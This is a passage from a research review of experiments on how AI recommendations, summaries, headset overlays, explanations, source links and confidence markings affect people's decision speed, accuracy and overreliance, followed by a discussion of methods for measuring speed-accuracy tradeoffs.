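They tested the displays online with 35 clinicians from six hospital systems, 22 of them still in specialist training. Each clinician watched 12 videos based on real cases, in which a voice reported what had happened to the patient and the examination findings. The reports lasted 91 seconds on average, and participants had until 30 seconds after the end to decide which treatments the patient needed. Findings appeared on the display as the voice reported them, but recommendations appeared only after the report ended. Participants had no AI help in three cases, the summary in three, and the summary with recommendations in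 six. The AI was simulated, and 9 of the 12 recommendations that each person was due to see were right.

### Did the recommendation make the difference?

The analysis covered 816 decisions by 34 clinicians. The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with the summary and recommendation as with no AI (p = .01). With the summary alone, they were 1.26 times as high, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .33). The two displays did not differ significantly (p = .15), so the experiment doesn't show that clinicians need the recommendation as well as the summary. No one saw the recommendation alone, so the experiment also can't show whether the summary was necessary.

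Neither display changed how long participants took to decide. However, the spoken report set much of the pace, and participants could read the display while listening, so a few seconds of extra reading might not have delayed them. In about half of the decisions, they chose a first answer before hearing any examination findings.

Accuracy depended on when people settled on their final answer:

| Help from the AI | Final answer chosen during the report | Final answer chosen after the report |
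|---|---|---|
| None | 56% correct | 55% correct |
| Summary | 55% correct | 65% correct |
| Summary and recommendation | 64% correct | 68% correct |

The recommendation can't fully explain the improvement. Answers chosen during the report, before any recommendation appeared, were more accurate in cases with a recommendation (64 percent) than in cases with only a summary (55 percent). Part of this gap exists because anyone who corrected a wrong answer after seeing the recommendation is counted in the right-hand column instead. But people switched from a wrong answer to a right one in only 15 of the 306 decisions with a correct recommendation. Chance may explain some of the rest, or people may have been more careful when they expected the system to give its own answer.

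In 134 of the 408 decisions with a recommendation, participants answered and moved on before it appeared. Those who did see a wrong recommendation changed a right answer because of it only twice. Overall, people were about as accurate when the recommendation was wrong as when it was right. This is reassuring about overreliance, but it also suggests that the advice had little influence.

An earlier recommendation would reach more clinicians before they decided, but it would be based on less information about the patient. Mastrianni and colleagues point out that the AI system therefore has its own tradeoff between accuracy and time. A system that analyzes X-rays can have its advice ready before the radiologist opens the image, but in a resuscitation the system usually receives information about the patient at the same time as the team, or later.

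### What the clinicians objected to

Eighteen participants said they considered the recommendations, and 12 said they ignored them. Some valued a conflicting recommendation because it made them stop and think, even if it turned out to be wrong. Others thought the advice lacked nuance or worried that it would bias them.

One surgeon objected to not knowing how the system had been trained or whose judgment it reflected. Few physicians in the earlier survey wanted this information on the display. The two views are compatible because clinicians can learn about a system's training and accuracy before using it, and don't need to read about them during an emergency.

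Participants also feared that overruling the AI could cause conflict in the team or count against them in court. A surgical resident said a junior doctor might be more afraid to disagree with the AI. If so, a recommendation could have more influence, good or bad, in a real hospital than in an anonymous online experiment.

They had fewer concerns about the summary, which one of them called "pretty objective". But a summary can also mislead by emphasizing the wrong finding or leaving out something that nobody has checked yet. Mastrianni and colleagues suggest showing which information is missing. They also suggest estimating how likely a scan is to change the recommendation, how long it will take, and how the patient might change in the meantime. This extra detail could help clinicians decide whether to wait for more information, but the researchers haven't tested it.

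### What ambulance crews say they can take in

Ambulance crews work in less controlled conditions than hospital teams. *From 911 to Hospital* reports interviews with 25 emergency medical technicians and paramedics in the United States. The interviews show how crews describe their work, but they don't measure how much information a person can absorb during a call.

Crews described scenes where so much happens at once that focusing on the most urgent treatment can make them miss other things. Nine said that under stress people fall back on their training rather than performing better than usual. They rely on protocols for the next step when they have little attention to spare.

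Emergency crews get a lot of information, and it is often wrong. Nineteen people described messages becoming distorted as they passed from caller to dispatcher to crew. One had gone to calls for abdominal pain and found patients in cardiac arrest. A display that added detail to a mistaken report would give the crew more to read and might make the report more convincing.

Almost all of the crews' equipment already requires them to look at something and use their hands. Fifteen of the 25 feared that AI would add to their cognitive load or distract them. Four thought it could take too long to use, especially if they had to check its answers against another source.

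Many of the uses the crews suggested would reduce their workload, such as calculating a drug dose, tracking which steps of a protocol they had completed, or recording when they gave each treatment. This fits the explanation that detail saved time in the drone results by doing part of the operator's work. But the crews were describing systems they would like to have, and nobody has timed them using one.

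### Slower but more accurate triage

One experiment with paramedics did find a clear tradeoff between speed and accuracy (Follmann, Ohligs and colleagues, 2019, *Technical Support by Smart Glasses During a Mass Casualty Incident*). In it, 31 paramedics sorted 12 actors with simulated injuries by how urgently they needed treatment. All the paramedics had just learned a standard sorting procedure and had it on a pocket card. Seven also wore smart glasses that took them through the procedure one question at a time, such as whether the patient was unconscious. The glasses displayed fixed rules and did not use AI.

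Without the glasses, paramedics took 16.6 seconds per patient and put 58 percent in the right category. When the glasses displayed the procedure, they took 37.0 seconds and got 92 percent right. At those speeds, sorting all 12 patients would take about 7 minutes instead of 3. Paramedics confused the most and least urgent categories in 8 percent of decisions without the glasses, and never with them. The delay was smallest for the most seriously injured patients.

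The paramedics without glasses never looked at their pocket cards, and many decided on instinct. The improvement may therefore have come from making paramedics follow the procedure rather than from giving them new information. Another four paramedics used the glasses to consult a physician by video, and were about as fast and accurate as those who saw the procedure. These groups were very small. Some of the extra time with the glasses may also have been spent recording the results digitally, which the paramedics without glasses didn't have to do.

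A later trial suggests that the glasses themselves were not essential. In *Augmented Reality for Guideline Presentation in Medicine*, Follmann, Ruhl and colleagues (2021) gave 40 volunteers a triage procedure on smart glasses and on a tablet. The volunteers were health professionals who did not specialize in emergencies, and they were slower and no more accurate with the glasses than with the tablet, according to *Applications of Augmented Reality for Prehospital Emergency Care* (Harari, Schulwolf and colleagues, 2025).

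Harari and colleagues reviewed 14 randomized trials of headsets for emergency care or training, with a total of 420 participants. Eight trials found a significant improvement, five found no significant difference and one found worse performance. In one trial, 68 emergency physicians, nurses and technicians counted casualties faster with a headset that used AI to detect people, and their accuracy did not change significantly. A computer can do almost all of the counting, whereas the triage glasses gave paramedics more steps. All 14 trials used simulations, although the review's summary mentions faster responses in "real-world applications".

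### Scanning or clutter

A responder using a tablet has to look back and forth between the screen and the scene. A headset can reduce this by overlaying the information on the scene, but the information can then cover what is behind it or distract from it. Making the overlay more transparent reveals more of the scene but makes text and symbols harder to read.

In *Clutter costs in head-mounted displays*, Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2025) compared placing a simple map on top of a landscape photograph with placing it beside the photograph. They showed the images in a headset to 54 psychology students and analyzed the results of 49. The students answered questions about the map, such as which of two mountains was higher, or looked for a camouflaged soldier or vehicle in the photograph.

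Participants took 7.90 seconds on average when the map covered the photograph and 7.45 when it was beside it. With the map on top, they made more errors in searching the photograph but fewer in reading the map. The best arrangement may depend on whether a mistake about the scene is worse than a mistake about the map. The experiment probably understates the advantage of an overlay, because both images were close together in the headset, and looking down at a tablet would take more effort.

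Warden and colleagues also varied how crowded the images were, with an average of 4, 15 or 22 icons on the map. When the map was on top, people became both slower and less accurate as either image became more cluttered. The extra icons didn't help anyone answer the questions, so the result is a good reason to remove irrelevant symbols from a headset. It provides little evidence about the effect of adding a useful warning or probability. It is also unclear how much a crowded map interferes with searching a scene, because the map and the photograph always became more crowded together in those trials.

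In *Effects of Head Mounted Display Clutter, Transparency, and Optical Distance*, Cardenas (2026) tested 54 people steering a simulated speedboat in two experiments. They took shorter routes when a crowded display appeared close to their eyes, but came near hazards more often when a crowded display was opaque. A display with more navigational information might help someone find an efficient route but make them less likely to see obstacles.

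### The most effective cue was the hardest to overrule

A headset can add a single cue that shows people where to look, instead of a whole map. *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier experiment in which 56 psychology students searched a room for one of 48 similar objects made of toy bricks. The students saw a picture of the target for five seconds, then looked for it with no help or with one of three cues: an arrow pointing to the object, a small map marking its position, or the picture of the target kept in view.

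The cues were always right for half of the students. For the other half, a similar object replaced the target in 17 percent of the trials. The arrow or map then indicated the wrong object, and the correct response was to report that the target wasn't there.

People were fastest with the arrow, which saved about 10 seconds compared with no help, and slightly slower with the map. With the picture, they took longer than with no help, because they still had to search the room and could now compare each object carefully with the picture. All three cues raised overall accuracy above the 65 percent that people achieved alone.

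When the arrow was right, people chose correctly 89 percent of the time, but when it was wrong they did so only 13 percent of the time. With the picture, they chose correctly 80 percent of the time when it was right and 43 percent when it was wrong. (The paper also reports that people were correct in 57 percent of the trials with a missing target and a picture, but that seems to be the share they got wrong.) The map misled people about as often as the arrow. People who overruled a wrong arrow took about 41 seconds, compared with 11 seconds for those who followed it.

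The arrow could still be the better choice. By these figures, it produces more correct answers overall than the picture if it is wrong less than about 23 percent of the time, and it is much faster. That calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, which they aren't if the user is a soldier deciding whether to shoot. It is also rough, because each student saw only two trials per cue in which the target was missing.

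The comparison between the arrow and the picture isn't entirely fair, either. In the trials with a missing target, the arrow pointed to the wrong object, but the picture still showed the right one. People with the picture had accurate information to check against, and nothing drew them to a particular mistake. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people follow a cue blindly just because it is effective. The obvious next step is to show the arrow and the picture together, so that people could go straight to the object and then check it. That would add detail when it is most useful, though people might still trust the arrow and ignore the picture.

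### AI suggestions in the responder's view

A headset can also place an AI's suggestion at its actual location in a building. Liu, Suma Rosenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?* with 32 people aged 18 to 28 from a university community. Participants stood in a two-floor building and had 20 seconds to choose which of four coffee machines would get them a coffee soonest, counting both the walk and the wait in line. The headset showed the machines either on a flat map or in an "X-ray" view, where the rooms, machines and waiting people appeared through the walls at full size. In half the trials, a simulated AI highlighted one machine.

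The best machine earned 1 point, the two middling ones 0.5 and the worst 0. The AI's own suggestions averaged 0.75.

| Display | Median score without AI | Median score with AI | Average time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat map | 0.88 | 0.88 | 12.1 seconds |
| X-ray view | 0.66 | 0.70 | 13.0 seconds |

The X-ray view made people slower and less accurate than the map did. The response times exclude trials in which participants ran out of time, which happened in 19 of 256 trials with the X-ray view and AI, and 8 of 256 with the map and AI. People sometimes thought a machine was close because they could see it through a wall, even though the walk to it was long. Overlapping figures also made the lines hard to count. The X-ray view was more realistic, but people could more easily read the two facts they needed on the map.

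Each set of eight trials included three poor suggestions. People accepted an average of 1.4 of these with the X-ray view and 0.7 with the map. Liu and colleagues conclude that the main problem was overreliance, but people also rejected the AI's suggestion for a worse option about twice as often with the X-ray view (1.6 times per set, compared with 0.8). They seem to have been worse at judging the suggestions in general with the X-ray view. In interviews, 22 of the 32 participants said that with the map they usually made their own choice before looking at the AI's, while with the X-ray view people often started from the AI's suggestion.

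Liu and colleagues also calculated times that left out the initial search for machines in the X-ray view. Without the search, people with AI help were faster with the X-ray view (11.2 seconds) than with the map (12.1). The search therefore helps to explain why the X-ray view was slower overall, but a responder in a burning building would still have to do it.

The X-ray view's one advantage was that people were more likely to point correctly to the machine after choosing. A responder who picks the right exit on a map may still set off in the wrong direction, so Liu and colleagues suggest letting people switch between views. They could choose an exit on the map, then use the X-ray view to reach it.

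## Do longer or richer AI search answers make people slower and more accurate?

The effect of a richer answer on speed and accuracy depends on what it adds. In recent experiments, longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Source links slowed people down and helped them catch a few more errors. Colored marks on doubtful figures doubled accuracy on a question the AI tended to get wrong, but also led people to do more searches. None of these experiments gave people a visible deadline, so applying the results to people in a hurry is partly guesswork.

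### What each addition lets a reader check

A written answer can be more detailed in several ways, and a designer can change each of them separately.

| Added detail | What the reader can check | Where the time goes |
|---|---|---|
| Length alone | Nothing new | Reading, and finding the part that matters |
| Reasons | Whether the argument is consistent and fits what the reader knows | Reading and thinking |
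| Source links | Whether another page supports the claim | Opening the page and finding the right passage |
| Quoted passages | Whether the source's own words support the claim | Reading the passage |
| Marks of confidence | Which claims most need checking | Almost none to see the mark, but another search to act on it |

Current AI systems often write more than most readers need. The expert answers in *Legal Research Bench* (2026), a test of AI legal research, average 536 words. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged about 2,320 words, while GPT-5.5 averaged about 990 and had the second-highest accuracy of the systems tested. Most of the extra text was headings, background and undisputed points. At 180 words a minute, roughly the speed in the timed reading experiment described earlier, the average expert answer takes about 3 minutes to read and the average Sonnet answer about 13.

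### A finished answer or a page of links

In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) compared AI answers with ordinary web search. They asked 90 people online to choose five times between two SUVs for a delivery business. The better SUV was the one with more cargo space for its length. Some people used a search engine that returned links. Others used a tool, built on GPT-3.5 in spring 2023, that wrote out an answer and its working but gave no links.

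People took 1.6 minutes per choice with the AI tool and 3.4 minutes with web search. On the first four choices, the two groups were about equally accurate (95 and 92 percent). On the fifth, the AI tool often got one vehicle's cargo space wrong, because it gave the figure with the rear seats up instead of folded down. On that choice, 93 percent of people with web search were right, compared with 47 percent of people with the AI tool.

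The people with the AI tool chose the vehicle it recommended, which was right for 24 of them and wrong for 27. They could have noticed in the tool's working that the cargo space was implausibly small for a large SUV, but nobody searched again after seeing it. They also rated the tool as highly for reliability as the other group rated web search.

The tradeoff between speed and accuracy depends on how often the AI is wrong. If one choice in 20 were like the fifth and accuracy were otherwise equal, people with the AI tool would lose about 2 percentage points of accuracy overall and save about half their time. That could be worthwhile for someone buying a car but not for someone looking up a drug dose.

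However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of detail. Web search gave people more information, but they had to find and combine it themselves, while the AI tool did the arithmetic for them. That may be the main reason people were faster with the AI tool.

### Longer explanations are more convincing

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, directly varied the length of explanations. They asked 179 people to estimate the probability that an AI's answer to a multiple-choice or trivia question was correct. The answers came from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had a median of 24 to 34. The shortest version gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it, in about 9 words.

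People were more confident in the AI's answer when the explanation was longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this ability as the probability that a person rates a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5. The average was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the least detailed answers. The models' internal probabilities scored about 0.75 to 0.78 on the same measure, so they contained useful information about the models' errors that the explanations did not convey.

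Most participants had no expertise in the multiple-choice topics, so they had little knowledge to check an explanation against. An expert might benefit more from the extra words. At 180 words a minute, a novice would spend about 35 seconds longer reading 115 words instead of 9, with no gain in judgment.

Weaker evidence suggests that a medium length is best. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 24 professionals judged whether 15 answers of 42 to 150 words, written by GPT-5 in August 2025, were correct. The researchers had made the conclusion wrong in seven of the answers but left the reasoning intact. People caught an estimated 54 percent of the errors in medium-length answers, compared with 25 percent in short ones and 31 percent in long ones.

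These estimates are imprecise, and the seven wrong answers were split among three length groups. The medium-length group may have contained the more obvious mistakes. Friedman and colleagues did not log reading time, so they can't say whether the longer answers were worth the time they took.

The content of the extra words probably matters more than their number. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) found that each additional 100 words in an AI tutor's reply was associated with about 20 percent lower odds that the student showed understanding in the next turn. Concrete elaboration was associated with higher odds, even after the analysis controlled for length. These are only correlations, and a tutor may write more for a student who is already confused.

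### Reasons and source links

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested reasons and links separately and recorded how long people took. Their 308 participants each answered eight difficult factual questions with two possible answers. For each question, participants saw an answer that the researchers had prepared in summer 2024, and half of these answers were deliberately wrong. Some included a paragraph of reasons from GPT-4o (up to 180 words), and some included three links from the AI search engine Perplexity.

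| What people saw | AI right: accuracy, time | AI wrong: accuracy, time |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67%, 63 seconds | 22%, 53 seconds |
| Answer and reasons | 78%, 65 seconds | 17%, 63 seconds |
| Answer and links | 73%, 74 seconds | 32%, 83 seconds |
| Answer, reasons and links | 80%, 78 seconds | 23%, 86 seconds |

Giving reasons for the AI's answer made people more likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. The reasons had no significant effect on how long people took, which is surprising because 180 words take about a minute to read. People must have skimmed the longer paragraphs or spent less time thinking for themselves.

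Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves, which exposed the mistake. One claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. Most people who saw one of these explanations still accepted the wrong answer, but they answered correctly 30 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent when the wrong explanation was consistent.

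Links slowed people down, especially when the AI was wrong. Kim and colleagues suggest that some participants found a conflict between the answer and the source and took time to resolve it. However, most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link. When people opened one, they took 2.11 minutes and were right 60 percent of the time, compared with 1.08 minutes and 49 percent when they didn't. Part of that difference may be because more careful people open more links. Some participants also said that just having links made an answer more credible, which could be harmful if the links don't support it.

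Whether links or reasons help more depends on how often the AI is wrong. When half of the answers were wrong, people were right 53 percent of the time with links alone and 48 percent with reasons alone. The same figures imply that reasons alone would beat links alone if the AI were wrong less than about 25 percent of the time, because the main benefit would then come from persuading people to accept correct answers. At an error rate of 10 percent, people would be right about 74 percent of the time with both, 72 percent with reasons and 69 percent with links. These estimates assume that people would treat each answer the same way if the AI were more reliable, which Kim and colleagues did not test.

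### Marking the doubtful parts

Confidence markings can direct people to the claims that most need checking. Spatharioti and colleagues tested this in a second experiment, with 120 people and three choices between SUVs. The tool used GPT-3, an older model that let the researchers see the probability it assigned to each number. One group saw numbers with a probability of 50 percent or less in red, a second group also saw the remaining numbers in green, and a third saw plain text.

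The AI's first answer about the third pair was often wrong. Of the people who saw plain text, 26 percent chose correctly, compared with 53 percent of those who saw doubtful figures marked in red and 58 percent of those who saw both red and green marks.

People became more accurate because they searched again, which took time. The paper's abstract says that the marks raised accuracy "without affecting other outcomes", but an earlier version, *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023), reports that both groups with marks were significantly slower on the third choice. They made 3.0 searches with red marks and 3.6 with red and green, versus 2.2 with plain text. On the first two choices, where the AI was mostly right, people with both colors were slightly slower but red marks alone caused no clear delay, so red marks added time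 mainly where searching again was useful.

The conditions were close to ideal for the marks. The researchers had given the model the correct measurements for every search except the first one about the third pair, so a red mark usually meant a real error and another search usually fixed it. If red marks often appeared on correct figures, people would waste time checking those figures or learn to ignore the marks. Even so, more than 40 percent of people shown the marks in this experiment chose the wrong vehicle.

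Knowing that an AI answer may be wrong is less useful to people who can't look for a better one. Steyvers and colleagues reanalyzed their data to see what would happen if the wording of an answer matched the model's internal confidence, so that "I am not sure" appeared only when confidence was low. People became better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. When they doubted the model's answer, they had only their own knowledge to replace it with.

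Showing an AI's confidence can also mislead people. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) describes an experiment with 1,364 people, in which those who saw an AI's answer and its stated confidence became much more confident. Accuracy mostly stayed between 60 and 75 percent in every group, whether people answered quickly or slowly.

In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) compared showing the AI's confidence with five other additions to its advice in a diabetes meal-planning task: a written explanation, a visual explanation, a request for the participant's own confidence, questions to prompt reflection, and a chart of past performance. Each of the 108 participants answered 20 questions alone, then with the AI's advice, and then with the advice and one of the six additions.

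The AI was right about 78 percent of the time, but its advice alone raised people's accuracy only from about 65 to 68 percent. When the AI was wrong, people abandoned 94 of the 203 answers they had initially got right.

The study is less clear about which additions helped. According to the abstract, confidence levels, written explanations and the performance chart improved accuracy. The results section instead reports significant gains with confidence levels and visual explanations, and it mixes up the labels of some conditions. Only confidence levels appear in both lists. They also tied with the performance chart for the lowest score on the researchers' estimate of how much information people had to process. But only 18 people tried each addition, and they always saw it on their third attempt at a question, so some of the gain may have come from another chance to think.

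### A chatbot or a dashboard

A chatbot answers questions, while a dashboard shows many figures at once. Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, with 134 managers in manufacturing and related industries. The managers all worked with the same simulated factory data, using either a chatbot built on GPT-4o or a dashboard of charts and filters. They did three tasks of increasing complexity, starting with finding the day of lowest consumption.

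| Task | Chatbot: accuracy, time | Dashboard: accuracy, time |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 93%, 81 seconds | 86%, 118 seconds |
| Medium | 87%, 209 seconds | 83%, 181 seconds |
| Complex | 47%, 380 seconds | 50%, 339 seconds |

The managers were clearly faster with the chatbot on the simple task. On the other two tasks, the differences in time and accuracy could be due to chance. The paper is inconsistent about accuracy on the simple task. Its main analysis shows an advantage for the chatbot, but according to its discussion, neither interface was reliably more accurate on any task.

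Figliè and colleagues suggest that the chatbot saves people from having to find information, but that harder tasks require them to compare many figures and remember earlier replies. A dashboard keeps those figures visible. This explanation is plausible, but everyone did the tasks in the same order, so people may also have become quicker with the dashboard through practice.

Participants rated their workload lower with the chatbot on all three tasks, although the gap shrank as the tasks became harder. (The advantage remained in the estimates, contrary to the claim in the discussion section that it disappeared.) On the two harder tasks, the work felt easier with the chatbot, but people were not reliably faster or more accurate, much as Yu and colleagues found with simpler tasks.

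Long conversations may also take more time. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) recorded average response times of 27.6 seconds in complex chatbot dialogues and 15.0 seconds in simple ones. People who typed longer replies took longer, so reading may account for only part of the difference.

### What might happen to someone in a hurry

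Figliè and colleagues did limit the time for each task, but they set generous limits and hid the countdown to avoid adding pressure. The nearest evidence about deadlines comes from Haduong and Smith's hotel-review experiment, in which the benefit of written reasons disappeared under a 30-second limit. Those participants were judging text, however, and had no way to search for more information. The following conclusions about hurried searchers are therefore inferences:

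- They will probably open fewer links. Most of Kim and colleagues' participants opened none even without a deadline, and opening one went with about an extra minute per question.
- A long answer will probably serve them worse than a short one, since they may stop before the important part but still find the length convincing.
- Marks on doubtful claims should help if there is time for another search or a safe alternative to fall back on. Otherwise, a mark may only make people hesitate.

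The age of the models also limits what these experiments can show about current AI search. The SUV experiments used models from 2023 or earlier, and Kim and colleagues deliberately made their AI much less accurate than the best systems of 2024. Newer models make fewer mistakes, so added detail brings a smaller benefit under the formula for the value of checking. But people may be no better at noticing the remaining errors, and might even catch a smaller share of them, as Gegoff and colleagues' participants did when the more detailed display came with a more reliable adviser.

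## How are speed, accuracy and cognitive load measured together?

A researcher comparing two displays has to decide when timing starts and stops, what counts as a correct decision, and how much extra accuracy justifies a given delay. Each choice can change which display looks better.

### When the clock starts and stops

Researchers can measure how long a person takes to first look at the relevant item, understand the system's recommendation, make a decision, or finish the whole task. An eye tracker can record the first look, but understanding is harder to time because people have to show it by answering a question, which takes time too. Definitions of speed vary widely among the studies covered in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025). Some timed the whole task, one timed how long people took to agree or disagree with the system, and another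 used people's own reports of whether the AI seemed to speed up or slow down their work.

The point at which timing starts matters most when the display takes time to appear. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, had 320 people judge from a short profile whether a student would pass a class or whether a person earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, and three-quarters also saw a written explanation, which was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive. The explanation appeared word by word, and timing started only when it was complete.

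Measured that way, only the extremely persuasive explanations clearly slowed people down. But the pauses between words averaged about 60 milliseconds, so a 100-word explanation would have taken about 6 seconds to appear. If timing had started when the prediction appeared, the neutral explanations would probably have seemed to slow people down too.

Timing only part of a task can also exaggerate a delay. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people made a decision alone and then reconsidered it after seeing the AI's suggestion. They took 4.0 times as long to reconsider with a written explanation as with none, and 1.9 times as long with highlights. If the initial decision took 20 seconds and reconsidering it without an explanation took 3, a written explanation would raise the total from 23 seconds to 32, an increase of about 40 percent.

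People in that experiment also took about half as long to reconsider when the AI's answer matched theirs as when it didn't. A more accurate AI will usually match competent users' answers more often, so its display may seem to speed up decisions even if the design is the same.

### What counts as accurate

People can reach a right decision by blindly following good advice, so researchers often measure the use of advice separately from the accuracy of the decision. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) asked students to steer a simulated ship away from a collision, with an adviser that gave the right direction in 28 of the 32 cases that required a turn. They recorded how often the students followed the advice and, separately, how far apart the ships passed. Compliance alone would not have distinguished students who followed good advice from those who followed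 the adviser into danger.

*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses two measures for cases where a person's initial answer differs from the AI's. One is how often people who were wrong switch to the AI's right answer, here called *r*. The other is how often people who were right keep their answer when the AI is wrong, here called *s*. A formula in *Beyond AI advice* connects these measures to final accuracy. If the person alone is right with probability *h* and the AI with probability *a*, and they make mistakes independently,

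$$\text{accuracy} = ha + h(1-a)s + (1-h)a\,r.$$

Suppose people are right 60 percent of the time on their own. A new display raises *r*, the share of their wrong answers they correct when the AI is right, from 60 to 80 percent. It also lowers *s*, the share of their right answers they keep when the AI is wrong, from 80 to 50 percent. With an AI that is right 80 percent of the time, final accuracy rises from 77 to 80 percent. With an AI that is right half the time, it falls from 66 to 61 percent. A researcher could therefore recommend the display based only on final accuracy with the better AI, or reject it based on resistance to bad advice.

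Measuring either *r* or *s* requires asking people for an initial answer, which changes how they use the AI, as the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues showed. Swaroop and colleagues' measure of overreliance needs no initial answer, but it also counts people who would have made the same mistake alone. Researchers can estimate how common such mistakes are by testing a group without AI.

### Tracing the whole curve

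Most experiments tell people to be both fast and accurate, and leave them to decide what that means. Heitz quotes the psychologist Ward Edwards on these instructions: "A computing machine would reject as insoluble a problem presented with such instructions." People who interpret the instructions differently will end up at different points on the same speed–accuracy curve.

The average speed and accuracy for a display give only one point on its speed-accuracy curve. Under time pressure, Swaroop and colleagues' participants scored 74 percent in 41 seconds when they saw the AI's advice first, and 76 percent in 55 seconds when they saw it after giving their own answer. Both points could lie on the same curve, with the second group more accurate only because it took longer.

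An experimenter can trace a curve by setting several deadlines for each display and plotting average accuracy against average response time at each deadline. According to Heitz, three deadlines are enough to describe the curve mathematically, though five to eight are common. The experimenter should first measure how long people take without a deadline, then choose deadlines that range from slightly below the shortest of those times to slightly above the longest. Deadlines that are too short make people guess, and ones that are too long have no effect. The deadlines should come in random order, ideally with each one repeated, because people improve with practice.

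Another method lets people answer only when they hear a signal, which comes at an unpredictable moment. They can't decide in advance to be hasty or careful, so differences in accuracy mainly reflect how much information they have absorbed. Heitz cites an experiment that compared signals with deadlines in the same people and found similar curves, though people did somewhat worse with signals.

Sorting the answers from a single condition into fast and slow ones saves effort but can mislead, as Heitz shows with simulated data. Average accuracy rose from 50 to 90 percent as the deadline lengthened, but within each deadline, slower answers could be more accurate, less accurate or about the same, depending on whether errors were faster or slower than correct answers.

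### When one display dominates another

A plot of accuracy against time shows when one display dominates another, meaning that it is at least as fast and at least as accurate, and better on at least one of the two. Under time pressure, seeing the advice first dominated working without AI, where people scored 51 percent in 44 seconds. However speed and accuracy are weighted, working alone could be preferable only if something else also matters.

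People were faster when they saw the advice first but scored slightly higher the other way, so neither method dominates, meaning that it does at least as well on both measures and better on one. However, the difference in scores was well within chance. If the true scores are equal, or slightly higher with the advice first, then showing it first does dominate. Even then, it may not dominate when people work at a different pace, because the two methods' speed-accuracy curves may cross.

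### Combining speed and accuracy in one score

When one display is faster and the other is more accurate, researchers often combine speed and accuracy into one score. The simplest is the number of correct answers per unit of time, called the rate correct score or throughput. The inverse efficiency score is the average time divided by the proportion correct. It normally uses only the times of correct answers, but the example below uses the overall averages. The percentages are Swaroop and colleagues' scores, which count a second-best medicine as half a correct answer.

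| Measure | Advice first | Advice second |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 74% | 76% |
| Average time | 41 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct answers per minute | 1.08 | 0.83 |
| Inverse efficiency | 55 seconds | 72 seconds |
| Overreliance | 59% | 44% |

Both scores clearly favor showing the advice first. People who saw the advice second would have had to answer 99 percent of questions correctly to match the 1.08 correct answers per minute of those who saw it first. The required accuracy is so high because the rate counts every second saved as time for another case. That makes sense for someone with a long queue of similar cases, but not for a planner searching for one lost hiker. The rate can also reward guessing, since someone who answers a yes-or-no question every second by tossing a coin would average 30 correct answers per minute.

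For a single decision, it is more useful to ask how much time a correct answer is worth. Seeing the advice second costs 14 seconds and adds 2 percentage points, so it is better only if a correct answer is worth more than

$$\frac{55-41}{0.76-0.74} = 700 \text{ seconds},$$

or nearly 12 minutes. If the true advantage were 6 points, which the data allow, the threshold would fall to 233 seconds. If there were no advantage, no value would be high enough.

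The harm done by mistakes matters even when there is a queue. In a 20-minute session, a person who sees the advice first gets about 21.7 cases right and 7.6 wrong, while a person who sees it second gets 16.6 right and 5.2 wrong. If a mistake does more than about twice as much harm as a correct answer does good, showing the advice second is better, even though it is slower.

None of these scores shows the difference in overreliance. The AI gave wrong or inferior advice in about 40 percent of cases, so in 20 minutes a person would accept about seven bad recommendations if the advice came first and about four if it came second. This difference would matter more if the AI's mistakes were more dangerous than the ones people make by themselves. A summary of the experiment should therefore report overreliance alongside any combined score.

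### Scores that balance the two

Other scores put speed and accuracy on a common scale by dividing each by its spread. The balanced integration score, or BIS, is

$$\text{BIS} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{mean accuracy}}{\text{spread of accuracy}} - \frac{\text{time} - \text{mean time}}{\text{spread of time}},$$

where the spreads are standard deviations across everyone's averages in all conditions. The linear integrated speed–accuracy score, or LISAS, instead adds a penalty for errors to a person's average time:

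$$\text{LISAS} = \text{time} + \text{error rate} \times \frac{\text{spread of time}}{\text{spread of errors}}.$$

These spreads come from the variation between one person's own answers. A higher BIS is better, and so is a lower LISAS.

Both scores implicitly set how much delay a gain in accuracy is worth. In Swaroop and colleagues' timed groups, the standard errors imply a spread of roughly 17 seconds in people's average times and 10 percentage points in their scores. BIS would then treat a 10-point gain as worth a 17-second delay, or a correct answer as worth 170 seconds. That is below the threshold of 700 seconds, so BIS would also favor showing the advice first. But this trade-off depends on how much the participants differed from each other rather than on how urgent the decision is.

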